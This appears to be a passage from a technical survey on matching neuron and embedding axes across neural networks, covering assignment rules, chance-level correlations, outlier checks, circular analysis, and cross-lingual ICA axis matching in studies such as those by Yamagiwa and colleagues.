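The optimal assignment can have a higher total correlation than the greedy one and still contain more false matches. Suppose that A1 and B1 both respond to cars, A2 responds to wheels and B2 to roads. Cars often appear with wheels and roads, so A1 correlates highly with B2, and A2 with B1. Greedy matching correctly pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 paired with B2. That match is false, but it is easy to spot because its correlation is only 0.20. The optimal assignment instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. Both matches are false, but their correlations of 0.80 and 0.85 make them look convincing.

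If A1 and B2 encoded the same property, and A2 and B1 encoded another, the optimal assignment would be right and the greedy one wrong. The table alone doesn't show which assignment is right.

### Negative correlations and unequal numbers of axes

All four rules can use absolute correlations instead of signed ones. A correlation of −0.8 then counts as much as 0.8, and the researcher flips the sign of one axis after matching. If the correlation between A3 and B2 were −0.60 instead of 0.30, A3's best partner would still be B3 by signed correlation, but it would be B2 by absolute correlation. B2's best partner is A1, so the mutual best rule would then keep only A1–B1.

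Absolute correlation makes sense for axes with arbitrary signs, such as principal components and tanh neurons. It's risky for ReLU neurons and SAE features, where a high value means something is present. A neuron that is active only for dogs would match one that is active for everything except dogs. Allowing both signs also makes high matching scores more likely to arise by chance.

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, define a one-to-one score that adds up signed correlations, so a neuron with a flipped sign would lower it. They write that the optimal score is 1 if two networks combine features identically apart from the order and signs of their neurons, but this is true only for absolute correlations.

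When two models have different numbers of axes, any one-to-one matching leaves some of the larger model's axes without a partner. FastText has 300 axes and BERT has 768, so Yamagiwa and colleagues stopped after 300 pairs, leaving 468 BERT axes unmatched. To line up five image models, they matched each of four models to the fifth and kept only the axes of the fifth that had a partner in every other model. This left 276 ICA axes and 292 PCA axes. PCA kept more axes even though its matches were weaker, so the number of axes kept is a poor measure of the quality of a greedy matching.

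Some methods also use the items left unmatched when one side is larger than the other. *SDR* (2026), a paper on scoring computer-written radiology reports, describes a method that first makes an optimal assignment and then compares each unmatched item with its closest counterpart on the smaller side. For neurons, this would amount to optimal assignment followed by semi-matching.

Leaving some neurons unmatched can distort comparisons among more than two networks. Khosla and Williams give an example with two networks, X and Y, that have three neurons each and nothing in common. A third network, Z, has six neurons, which are copies of the three in X and the three in Y. Semi-matching gives a perfect score of 1 from X to Z and from Y to Z, although X and Y score 0 with each other. One-to-one assignment that leaves the extra neurons unmatched gives the same scores. Under both rules, a wide layer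 therefore tends to get high similarity scores with other layers.

### The first large neuron-matching study

Li and colleagues used both semi-matching and one-to-one assignment in their 2015 study. They trained four networks on ImageNet, each a slightly modified AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The original design split some layers into two groups of neurons to fit on two graphics processors. Li and colleagues removed the split so that any grouping would come from training. Only the random initial weights differed between the networks, and their accuracy ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%.

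They then ran the ImageNet validation images through two of the networks and correlated the neurons layer by layer. The first layer has 96 neurons and the next four have between 256 and 384 each. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it didn't matter that the average output of the most active neuron in the second layer ranged from 49 to 120 across the four networks.

In the first layer, the correlation between a neuron and its best partner ranged from near 1 to about 0.3. Li and colleagues looked at the image patches that activated each neuron most. The best-matched neurons responded to nearly the same patterns, while the worst-matched seemed to have no counterpart. They concluded that networks learn some features reliably and others only in some training runs.

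The average correlation was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. Li and colleagues also describe the fifth layer as one of the best matched, but that depends on the measure. In that layer, 75% of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5, a larger share than in any other layer except the fourth.

For the mutual-information check, Li and colleagues took 60,000 random activations and sorted each neuron's values into bins that each held 5% of the values, plus a bin for values near zero. For each pair of neurons, they then measured how much knowing one neuron's bin reveals about the other's.

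#### Six neurons and five partners

Semi-matching and one-to-one assignment agreed for most first-layer neurons, especially those with high correlations. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse.

Li and colleagues suggest that poor matches can arise when, for example, one network uses six neurons to represent human faces and the other uses five. Five of the six can each have a reasonable partner, but the rule requires every neuron to have one, so the sixth is forced to pair with whatever neuron is left, which may have almost nothing to do with faces.

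The face example is hypothetical, but in the same study Li and colleagues found groups of unequal size. When they clustered the neurons of both networks by correlation, one cluster contained four neurons from the first network and three from the second, all of which responded to green objects.

Li and colleagues cite the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which in its standard form maximises the number of pairs regardless of how strongly each pair is correlated. The Hungarian method solves the problem they describe, so it is the better choice for repeating the study.

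### Soft and partial matching

Khosla and Williams designed soft matching for layers of different sizes. Each of the N_A axes in model A has a weight of 1/N_A, and each of the N_B axes in model B has room for a weight of 1/N_B. The method distributes all of A's weight over B's axes, and may split one axis between several partners. If Pᵢⱼ is the weight that goes from axis i to axis j, the score is the largest possible value of

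Σ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

If a comparison covered only the eleven face neurons, each of the six would have a weight of 1/6 and each of the five would have room for 1/5. Five of the six could each be matched to a different one of the five, leaving room for 1/30 in each partner. The sixth neuron's weight could then be split equally among the five partners, since 5 × 1/30 = 1/6. In the example with X, Y and Z, soft matching gives a score of 0.5 between Z and each of the smaller networks, because each has counterparts for only half of Z.

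Published soft-matching scores aren't always comparable. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) blends each axis's partners into one column before correlating the axis with it. If an axis correlates at 0.5 with each of two equally weighted, uncorrelated partners, the formula above gives 0.5 but the blend gives 0.71. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends soft matching to whole networks by matching layers and neurons at the same time.

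Soft matching still forces pairs, because each axis's full weight must be assigned to axes in the other network. When the two networks have equal numbers of axes, it gives the same result as optimal one-to-one assignment. Li and colleagues compared layers of equal size, so soft matching would have forced the same bad pairs.

#### Leaving axes unmatched

Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) address forced pairs in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* by matching only a chosen share s of the weight and leaving out whatever would match worst.

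In the three-by-three example, partial matching with s = 2/3 keeps two pairs, A1–B2 and A2–B1, with a total of 1.65. The mutual best rule also discards weak matches and keeps two pairs, but they are different ones, A1–B1 and A3–B3. With s = 1/3, partial matching keeps only A1–B1, so A1's partner depends on how much of the network the researcher chooses to match.

Kapoor and colleagues compute the total mismatch for many values of s and choose the elbow, the point where the mismatch starts to rise most sharply. In a simulation with 100 real counterparts, they added 20 noise neurons to one network and 90 to the other. The elbow was at 0.47, or 90 of the larger network's 190 neurons, so the method discarded the noise but was slightly too strict.

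A second simulation shows how forced pairs can change a conclusion. The reference network has 100 neurons. Candidate A has counterparts for all 100, plus 60 noise neurons. Candidate B has 100 neurons, 80 of which have counterparts in the reference.

| Method | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | 0.339 | 0.415 |
| Partial soft matching | 0.715 | 0.645 |

Soft matching ranks candidate B higher because it must match candidate A's noise neurons. Partial matching ranks A higher, which is correct if those extra neurons really are noise. If they were features that the reference network lacks, there would be good reason to penalize A for them.

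No list of correct pairs exists for trained networks, so Kapoor and colleagues compared their partial matching method with a slow alternative that removes neurons one at a time and repeats the whole matching after each removal. On two image classifiers trained from different random starts, removing the neurons that partial matching ranked lowest gave nearly the same scores as the slow method. Removing the neurons with the lowest correlations in an ordinary soft matching did much worse. The top tenth of matches also looked correct, because the images that most activated the two neurons in a pair were nearly identical.

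Brain scans offer a better test of false matches. Kapoor and colleagues matched voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures, between two people who had viewed the same images. Each test combined two visual areas, and a match counted as correct if both voxels came from the same area. Partial matching was more accurate than soft matching for all 15 pairs of areas. The largest gain was from 83.3% to 97.1%, but partial matching achieved this by matching only 42% of the voxels.

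In 11 of the 15 cases, however, the elbow method kept at least 95% of the voxels, and accuracy usually rose by about a percentage point or less. Kapoor and colleagues warn that a value of s near either extreme often means there is no real elbow. A simpler rule dropped voxels whose responses weren't reliable across repeated viewings. At its stricter threshold, this rule was more accurate than partial matching in eight cases and less accurate in six.

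Partial matching can also bring back the problem with wide layers. If s is 0.5 in the example with X, Y and Z, the method can ignore half of Z, and each smaller network can match the rest perfectly. So a partial-matching score means little unless the researcher also reports s.

None of these rules helps when the two networks' axes mix features differently, as with the rotated cars and Italy axes. Longon and colleagues give an example in which neurons in one network combine features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while neurons in the other combine 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. If the features are independent and equally weighted, a neuron has a correlation of only 0.5 with each of the two neurons in the other network that share a feature with it.

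They also trained pairs of small networks to represent 64 known features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Comparing SAE features instead of neurons greatly increased the soft-matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the score for the networks with 8 neurons, possibly because the two networks in each pair had learned few of the same features.

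## How large a match chance alone can produce

Most assignment rules give every axis a partner, even when the two models have nothing in common. Suppose a researcher picks one axis from each model in advance, runs 1,000 words through both models and gets a correlation of 0.09. Only about two in a thousand pairs of unrelated axes would reach that by chance. But if 0.09 is the best correlation among 300 candidates, it isn't evidence of a match, because the best of 300 unrelated candidates averages about 0.09.

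The calculations below, including those that apply a published formula to new numbers, are original illustrations and not published results.

### The best of many candidates

If both columns have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is the average of n products, one per input. For unrelated axes, these products have mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging n independent quantities divides their standard deviation by √n, so the correlation has a standard error of about 1/√n, or 0.032 for 1,000 inputs.

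Measured in standard errors, the correlation roughly follows a Gaussian distribution, whose probability of exceeding t is less than e^(−t²/2). Among m candidates, the expected number above t is therefore less than m × e^(−t²/2). This equals 1 when t = √(2 ln m), so

best chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln m / n)

For 300 candidates and 1,000 inputs, the formula gives 0.107 for the highest correlation. This is slightly above the true average of 0.091 because the Gaussian tail is thinner than e^(−t²/2). A full table for two models with 300 axes each has 90,000 cells. The formula gives 0.151 for the highest cell, and the true average is 0.138.

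The table shows the average highest correlation between unrelated axes. Its last column is for models the size of the largest that Dravid and colleagues compared.

| Inputs | Standard error of one pair | Best of 300 | Best in 300 × 300 | Best in 2 million × 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

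Adding inputs lowers the chance level much more than removing candidates does. Quadrupling the number of inputs halves the chance level, while squaring the number of candidates multiplies the formula's result by only 1.4. Matching by absolute correlation has the same effect as doubling the number of candidates, and raises the average best correlation among 300 candidates from 0.091 to 0.098.

The simple formula fails with very few inputs. For 300 candidates and ten inputs it gives 1.07, which is impossible for a correlation. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derived a version that never exceeds 1:

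√(1 − m^(−2/(n−2)))

This gives 0.87 for ten inputs and 0.107 for 1,000, the same as before. Zhang proved that when there are many candidates, their highest absolute correlation with an unrelated Gaussian axis rarely goes much above this value. The inputs must be independent, but the candidates can have any distribution and can depend on each other.

### Corrections for many tests

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a whole table. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false match among 90,000 cells below 5%, each cell has to pass a test that an unrelated pair would pass once in 1.8 million tries. With 1,000 inputs, that requires a correlation of about 0.153.

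Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the average share of false alarms among the pairs that pass, as Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues explain in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. The usual procedure sorts the pairs by p-value, the probability that an unrelated pair would correlate at least as strongly. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/90,000, then keeps the first k pairs. If 100 pairs pass, the threshold is a correlation of about 0.12.

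Counting false discoveries is harder with more than two models. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar grouped matching ICA components from the brain scans of several people in *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* (2013). A group of ten true counterparts has 45 links between its members. If one false link adds an eleventh component, 1 of the 46 links is false, but 1 of the 11 components is false. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar therefore limited the share of false components rather than the share of false links. Their p-values come from a test based on random rotations, which the next section describes.

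A "false alarm" in these tests is a pair whose true correlation is zero. Two axes can pass any of these thresholds without encoding the same property if both partly follow word frequency.

### Inputs that repeat or resemble each other

All the figures so far assume independent inputs. Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers, and suspected it in another 36%.

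The pairs in a bilingual dictionary are not all independent, because one word can have several translations. The 11,965 English–Spanish pairs that Yamagiwa and colleagues used contain only 4,991 different English words. If all the pairs were independent, the largest chance correlation in their 300 × 300 table would average 0.040. If each English word counts as only one observation, the average rises to 0.062. Using many images with the same class name causes a similar problem.

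Observations can also be related because they are close together in time. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) compared three multimodal models, which process several kinds of input, on 13,383 time points from the television series *Friends*. It selected about 185 sparse features per model that tracked brain activity, then matched them between models with the Hungarian method. Matched features had an average absolute correlation between 0.51 and 0.53.

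To measure the chance level, the experimenters shifted one model's series in time by 12,044 amounts, moving whatever ran off the end back to the start. Each shift breaks the pairing but leaves neighbouring time points as similar as before. The highest average after any shift was 0.038 or 0.039, depending on the pair of models, so the real matches are far above chance. But with 13,383 independent inputs, the best of 185 unrelated candidates would average only about 0.025. The difference probably arises partly because consecutive moments of an episode are alike, which leaves fewer independent observations.

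### Related candidates and weighted sums

Candidates that resemble each other are less of a problem. If some of model B's axes are near copies of each other, there are fewer separate chances of a high correlation, so the simple formula overestimates the chance level. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, simulated 1,000 unrelated candidates and then made 500 of them correlate with each other at 0.8. This only modestly changed the highest correlations that arose by chance.

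Allowing weighted sums of candidates matters much more. Fan and colleagues give an example from genetics, with 90 people and measurements from 47,292 gene probes. A standard method selected 25 probes to predict the activity of one gene, and the prediction correlated at 0.92 with the real values. By Zhang's formula, the best single probe out of that many unrelated ones could reach about 0.47, and the method combined 25. Fan and colleagues suggest calling such a correlation spurious unless it is higher than at least 90% or 95% of those the same search finds in unrelated data.

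They also show that when s uncorrelated candidates are chosen out of m, n times the squared chance correlation behaves like the sum of the s largest of m squared Gaussian values. With n = 1,000 inputs, the best weighted sum of five out of 300 unrelated axes would therefore reach a chance correlation of about 0.19, twice that of the best single axis. Weighted sums of neurons, like those Li and colleagues used to predict a neuron in another network, need a correspondingly higher threshold.

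### One word can create a match

The chance levels above also assume that extreme values are rare. Suppose two axes are unrelated except that one of the 1,000 words scores 15 standard deviations above the mean on both. The correlation is the average of 1,000 products, one per word, so this word alone adds 15 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.225. That is about seven standard errors, and more than the 0.138 expected for the best cell in a 300 × 300 table.

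*On Jiang's asymptotic distribution of the largest entry* (2010) gives a condition under which the light-tailed theory applies to the highest correlation in a table. Roughly, with n inputs, it must be very unlikely that the standardized values of two axes on any one input have a product above √(n ln n). For 1,000 inputs this limit is 83, far below 225.

Tails this heavy are common among ICA axes because ICA searches for directions with extreme values. The word in the example would give its axis an excess kurtosis of about 49. For the English embeddings of Yamagiwa and colleagues, the median across axes was 30 and the mean was 130. They measured this over 50,000 words, so a single word would have less influence there than in a sample of 1,000.

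Even rare coincidences like this can produce many false matches. If each axis had one such word, chosen at random, any two axes would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing it. A 300 × 300 table would then contain about 90 such pairs, and about a quarter of model A's axes would have at least one false partner with a correlation near 0.225.

#### Checks for outliers

The standard remedies limit the influence of extreme values, but a sparse axis often gets its meaning from those values. The table gives the expected correlation for the pair above and for two axes that really do encode cars, ignoring sampling error of about 0.03. Both car axes score 8 standard deviations above the mean on the same ten car words, and their values on the other 990 words are unrelated noise.

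| Method | One shared outlier | Ten car words |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Rank correlation | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Drop the top 1% of words | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clip values at 5 standard deviations | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Give one axis a Gaussian shape | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Leave out the most influential word | 0.00 | 0.62 |

Rank correlation replaces each value with its position in the sorted list. The highest of 1,000 words is then only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so a single word can add at most 0.003 to the correlation. But the order of the 990 irrelevant words mostly determines the result, so the real match can no longer be detected. This is less of a problem for SAE features, which are exactly zero on most inputs. Tied values share the same rank, so the zeros add no noise.

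Trimming drops the most extreme inputs. In this example the top 1% is exactly the ten car words, so trimming deletes the feature. Clipping keeps those words but reduces their values to a limit, which preserves much more of the match. The result depends on the limit, so the researcher should set it before looking at the correlations.

One compromise is to change the shape of only one axis. Zhang points out that a transformation can make an axis Gaussian, for example by replacing each rank with the corresponding value from a Gaussian distribution. His bound then holds however heavy the other axis's tails are. The car match falls to 0.22 but stays above the chance level for the whole table, while the match produced by the single outlier does not.

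The best check here is to remove each word in turn, recalculate the correlation and report the lowest value. This takes little computation because the word's contribution can be subtracted from the sums. If a word appears in several pairs, the researcher has to remove all of them together. The check can miss a false match produced by two or three outliers, because removing one leaves the others in place. It also rejects real matches between features that respond to only one word in the sample, and the only remedy is to add inputs on which those features should be active.

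### Choosing and measuring on the same inputs

Even a real match can look stronger than it is. A candidate's measured correlation is its true correlation plus some error, and picking the highest favours candidates whose error is positive, so the reported correlation is too high on average. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis or "double dipping", and debated it at length around 2009 after finding it in many brain-scanning studies.

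Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, examined studies that had correlated brain activity with measures of personality or emotion. Some reported correlations above 0.8, but Vul and colleagues estimated that even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.75, because both kinds of measurement are noisy. They asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had calculated their results, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality or emotion measure, selected the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data.

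To show how large chance correlations can be, Vul and colleagues compared temperatures at a weather station on Adak Island in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks and other securities over ten trading days. They kept only the securities with a strong correlation, and these averaged −0.87. Zhang's formula gives a chance level of 0.93 for this many candidates and ten observations, so chance alone can explain the result.

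Correcting for many tests helps decide whether a correlation is above zero, but the pairs that pass still have inflated correlations. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated this with simulated brain scans. They created a region that responded equally to conditions A and B but not to D, and located it by testing for a difference between A and D with a proper correction. When they compared A with B in the same data, they found a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations, compared with the roughly 5 expected from a valid test.

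Kriegeskorte and colleagues also count sorting as selection. A matching is usually shown as a heatmap of the correlation matrix, sorted so that matched axes lie along the diagonal. This sorting would produce a visible diagonal even for two unrelated models. With 300 axes, 1,000 inputs and each axis matched to its best partner, the diagonal would average 0.09 and the rest of the matrix about zero.

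A scatterplot of a matched pair can reveal an outlier, such as the word at 15 standard deviations, but a plot without outliers doesn't show that the match is real. In the joint article by Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, Thomas Nichols calls scatterplots of selected data essential for making sure that outliers haven't caused the result. Vul and colleagues warn that such plots can look convincing even when the data are pure noise.

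The inflation can make reported correlations misleading when the true match is weak. Nichols notes that the inflation shrinks towards zero as the true effect grows relative to the noise. For example, a partner with a true correlation of 0.5 over 1,000 inputs will almost always beat 299 unrelated candidates, so picking the highest correlation adds hardly any bias.

### Measuring again on held-out inputs

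The solution is to choose partners on one set of inputs and measure their correlations on another. Longon and colleagues do this in their study of superposition. They find each neuron's best partner using training images, then keep those partners and average their correlations over test images:

score = (1/N_A) Σ r_test(i, partner of i)

When partner axes are chosen on one set of inputs and their correlation is measured on another, chance errors in the second set are as likely to lower the correlation as to raise it, because they did not affect the choice. For two unrelated models with 300 axes each and 1,000 inputs in each set, the average correlation between partners would drop from 0.09 on the first set to about zero on the second.

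Holding out inputs also catches many false matches caused by accidental outliers. If one word created the match, the correlation disappears in the held-out set, which doesn't contain that word. This works only if the two sets share no words, so a researcher using a bilingual dictionary should split it by word and keep all of a word's translations in the same set.

The data has to be split before any choice based on the correlations, including the sign of an axis, a threshold or the share of axes to match. Kriegeskorte and colleagues show the effect of splitting too late, using brain scans to predict which of two questions people were answering about pictures they were looking at. When they selected voxels using all the data and only then divided it into training and test sets, accuracy was above 90%, but it was just as high when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected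 voxels without using the test data, accuracy fell to the chance level of 50% for both the scans and the random numbers. They could still identify the kind of object pictured from the real scans about 75% of the time, so part of the original finding was real.

Splitting the data leaves fewer inputs for each step. Cross-validation reduces this problem by dividing the inputs into parts, for example five, and holding out each part in turn. The matching must be repeated from scratch each time. If an axis gets different partners in different rounds, that suggests its match is unreliable.

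Held-out correlations become inflated again if a researcher reports only the high ones. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed with Vul and colleagues that the published correlations were too high, but mainly blamed small samples. He simulated studies with 20 people and a true correlation of 0.4, testing for significance at p < 0.005. Only correlations above 0.6 could pass, and those that did averaged 0.69, even though no one had selected voxels using the same data. He also cites a real study of 14 people that found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84, and a follow-up by the same group with 53 people that found −0.28. This inflation should be smaller for networks, which can usually process thousands of inputs, but a reported average should still include pairs that had low correlations on the held-out inputs.

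Testing on new inputs only shows whether the match holds for the same two networks. In the joint article, Vul accepts new scans of the same people for a claim about a brain region located separately in each person, but wants new people for a claim that a particular place in the brain has the same function across the population. By the same logic, a claim that networks of a certain kind generally learn a feature should be tested on newly trained networks as well as new inputs.

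## Matching word-embedding axes across languages and text models

Word embeddings suit axis matching well because dictionaries supply thousands of paired inputs, and anyone who reads the language can judge what an axis encodes from its top words. Yamagiwa and colleagues used word embeddings to make one of the boldest claims about shared axes, describing those they found with ICA as "nearly universal" across languages.

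### Seven languages

Yamagiwa and colleagues used published fastText vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, each with its own training text. They applied ICA separately to the 300-dimensional vectors of 50,000 words per language, then used the greedy rule to match the English axes with those of each other language. Each comparison covered between 4,821 and 4,996 different English words and their translations. They averaged each English axis's correlations with its six matches and sorted the axes by this average.

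For English and Spanish, the correlation matrix of the first 100 axes has a clear diagonal and is close to zero almost everywhere else. The five best-matched axes concern first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. A second plot shows the values of the top five English words on each axis and of their translations. The translations mostly have high values on the matching axis and low values on the others. The English words fit this pattern too, but that was expected because they were picked for their high English values. Yamagiwa and colleagues (2024) also found that "boat" has its largest value on the ships-and-sea axis in all seven languages.

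Matching and sorting alone produce a diagonal, so the plots need a comparison. Yamagiwa and colleagues put PCA axes through the same steps, with the same words and greedy rule. The PCA diagonal was much fainter, and many correlations off the diagonal were clearly different from zero. Greedy matching alone therefore can't explain the clear diagonal.

PCA is an imperfect control because its axes have shorter tails than ICA axes, so a few extreme words are less likely to produce accidental matches. This difference probably matters little here, since with about 5,000 words, one word that scores 15 standard deviations above the mean on both axes adds only 0.045 to the correlation. Matching the ICA axes with a shuffled dictionary would test for accidental matches more directly.

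The plots show only the best-matched third of the 300 axes, so they give little information about the rest. The best-matched axis, first names, is also easier to match in some languages because a name like "Mike" is spelled the same in English and Spanish. Spanish text that mentions Mike may well be quoting English sources. The English data also contains some foreign text, since the top ten words on the English ships-and-sea axis include the Chinese character for "sea". Shared spelling can't explain matches on ordinary words between English and Arabic or Hindi, but stray foreign text could contribute to them.

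### Other text models

The comparison between fastText and BERT tests whether different algorithms produce the same axes within one language. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran English news sentences through BERT to get 100,000 vectors, applied ICA, and matched the resulting axes with the English fastText axes. The diagonal was again clear for ICA and much weaker for PCA. The first five shared axes concerned first names, community, ships and the sea, verbs, and numbers.

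Yamagiwa and colleagues illustrated these matches with the top five fastText words on each axis and three randomly chosen BERT occurrences of each word. Random selection makes the test fair because it includes occurrences where the word means something else, such as "shore" in the verb "shore up". The weakest of the first five axes was the community axis, whose top words included "people" and "those". They suggest that words this dependent on context are less likely to have high values on any single axis.

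In the 2024 paper, Yamagiwa and colleagues extended the comparison to five models. They matched the axes of GloVe, another set of word vectors, with those of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, and reported more than 100 axes common to all five. PCA again showed no such pattern. The count of common axes comes from looking at a plot, which makes the matches look better than the earlier plot did. When a word occurred several times, Yamagiwa and colleagues plotted the occurrence with the highest value on the axis in question. This selection makes the ICA matches look more consistent than they are, but the contrast with PCA still holds because they did the same for PCA.

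The models don't share every axis. For one occurrence of "ultraviolet", GPT-2 and Pythia had a high value on an axis for light. In BERT and RoBERTa, the five axes with the highest values included colours and the environment but not light. The researchers gave priority to sentences containing "ultraviolet" to study the word, which may have helped create the light axis. Most of the top entries on GPT-2's light axis are occurrences of "ultraviolet" or "light".

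### Translating words with matched axes

Yamagiwa and colleagues also measured how useful the matching is for translation. They matched axes on one part of a dictionary and tested the matching on 1,500 held-out English words per language. For each English word, they looked for the closest vector among 50,000 words in the other language, correcting for words that are close to almost everything. They averaged the results over Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian.

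They compared ICA and PCA with two methods that fit a map to known translations, one allowing any linear map and the other only a rotation. They used two collections of fastText vectors, the independently trained ones from the main experiment and MUSE, whose publishers had already aligned the languages with each other. They also repeated each test after the random distortion described earlier.

| Method | Independent vectors | Same, distorted | Pre-aligned vectors | Same, distorted |
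|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 84.7% | 55.3% | 78.9% | 51.4% |
| Rotation | 85.0% | 18.7% | 78.4% | 20.2% |
| Matched ICA axes | 19.5% | 18.6% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Matched PCA axes | 0.9% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.4% |

A random guess would be right about once in 50,000 tries, so 19.5% accuracy is strong evidence that many of the matches are real. But a linear map achieves more than four times that accuracy from the same dictionary, so the vectors evidently share much information that matching one axis at a time doesn't capture. The accuracy of axis matching also fell with distance from English, from 27.2% for Spanish to 11.3% for Russian.

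The paper calls ICA an unsupervised method that performs comparably to the supervised ones. Although ICA itself uses no translations, the paper acknowledges in its appendix that matching the axes does. ICA performs as well as the rotation only when the vectors have been distorted, and it always performs much worse than the linear map.

The distortion test also puts the fitted maps at an unnecessary disadvantage. Random stretching changes which words are close together, and the fitted maps' translations are looked up in this stretched space. ICA avoids the problem because whitening removes the stretching, but a rotation fitted after whitening both languages would avoid it too. Yamagiwa and colleagues didn't test this combination, so the result shows an advantage of whitening more than of ICA's particular axes.

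The paper suggests that ICA did better on the MUSE vectors because those were already aligned. This is unlikely, because accuracy stayed at 43.3% in the distortion test, where multiplying each language's vectors by a different random matrix destroyed any linear alignment. Some other difference between the two collections, such as the training text, is a better explanation.

### Could ICA have invented the axes?

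With too few inputs, ICA can find axes in pure noise. Yamagiwa and colleagues consider this unlikely here because the risk depends on the ratio of dimensions to inputs, d/n, which is only 300/50,000 = 0.006.

A rough calculation suggests that the typical axis isn't an accident of searching through noise. In 300 whitened dimensions, a typical word's vector has length √300, or about 17.3, so a direction that points straight at one word gives that word a value of 17.3. In otherwise Gaussian data with 50,000 words, this single word would give the axis an excess kurtosis of about 17.3⁴/50,000 = 1.8, which is roughly the most that a search through noise could find. The real axes had a median excess kurtosis between 11.8 for Chinese and 30.1 for English. With only 5,000 words, noise could produce an excess kurtosis of 18, more than the median for Chinese.

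Failures with smaller samples are consistent with this. In *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) applied ICA to collections of at most 5,000 pairs of texts. With many components, ICA either failed to converge or gave no clear signal, so they used 32.

The argument treats the 50,000 words as independent, but they aren't. The top entries on the English axis for cars include "car", "car.", "car-" and "car-and", which presumably have similar vectors. Five near-copies of one word could raise the kurtosis from 1.8 to about 9, even if they differed only in punctuation. A low d/n also doesn't show whether an axis in one language has a counterpart in another. The evidence for that has to come from the matching, which used about a tenth as many words.

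### Which axes return when ICA runs again

The original study used one ICA solution per language, although FastICA's result can depend on its random start. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, checked how often this happens, using the same fastText vectors for English, Japanese and Chinese. (This is a different Li from the one who led the 2015 study of image classifiers.)

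They used a method called Icasso, which repeats ICA and looks for components that keep coming back:

1. Run ICA ten times from different random starts. With 300 axes per run, this gives 3,000 components per language.
2. Measure the similarity of each pair of components from different runs by the absolute value of their correlation.
3. Put every component in its own cluster, then keep merging the two most similar clusters until 300 remain.
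4. Give each cluster a quality score, which is the average similarity within the cluster minus the average similarity between its members and all other components.

If a component is identical in all ten runs and uncorrelated with every other component, its cluster scores 1. If ten components instead correlate at 0.7 with each other and at 0.02 with all others, the average similarity within their cluster is (10 × 1 + 90 × 0.7)/100 = 0.73, which includes each component's similarity of 1 with itself. Subtracting 0.02 gives a score of 0.71.

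Li, Matsuda and Yanaka set their threshold at 0.8 because the scores dropped sharply below that point. Of the 300 clusters in each language, 118 passed in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. Well over half of the axes in every language did not reappear reliably across runs, even though every run used the same vectors. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem with random seeds. A researcher who matches axes from a single run can't tell which ones are unreliable.

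There are several possible causes. If the data contain fewer independent sources than the number of components requested, the remaining components hold only noise, as *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) points out. Some features may also be too closely related for ICA to separate consistently. For two independent axes with variance 1, the product of their squared values averages 1, but *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) reports an average of 2.96 for a pair of ICA axes that both concern international organisations. Their top words are "organization" and "international" on one axis and "unesco" and "itu" on the other, and "interpol" is near the top of both. ICA could plausibly divide such a topic differently when run from slightly different starting points.

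Li, Matsuda and Yanaka suggest that English has the most stable axes because it was the source language of the dictionary. This seems doubtful, because the dictionary determined only 6,903 of the 50,000 words in each language and played no part in training the vectors. Fewer Japanese axes than Chinese axes were stable, which is also puzzling. The Japanese axes were more non-Gaussian in the original study, and ICA should find strongly non-Gaussian axes more easily.

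### A significance test from brain imaging

Li, Matsuda and Yanaka decided which stable axes had counterparts in another language by using the test that Hyvärinen and Ramkumar designed for comparing brain scans from several people. English, Japanese and Chinese took the place of the people, and words took the place of points in the brain.

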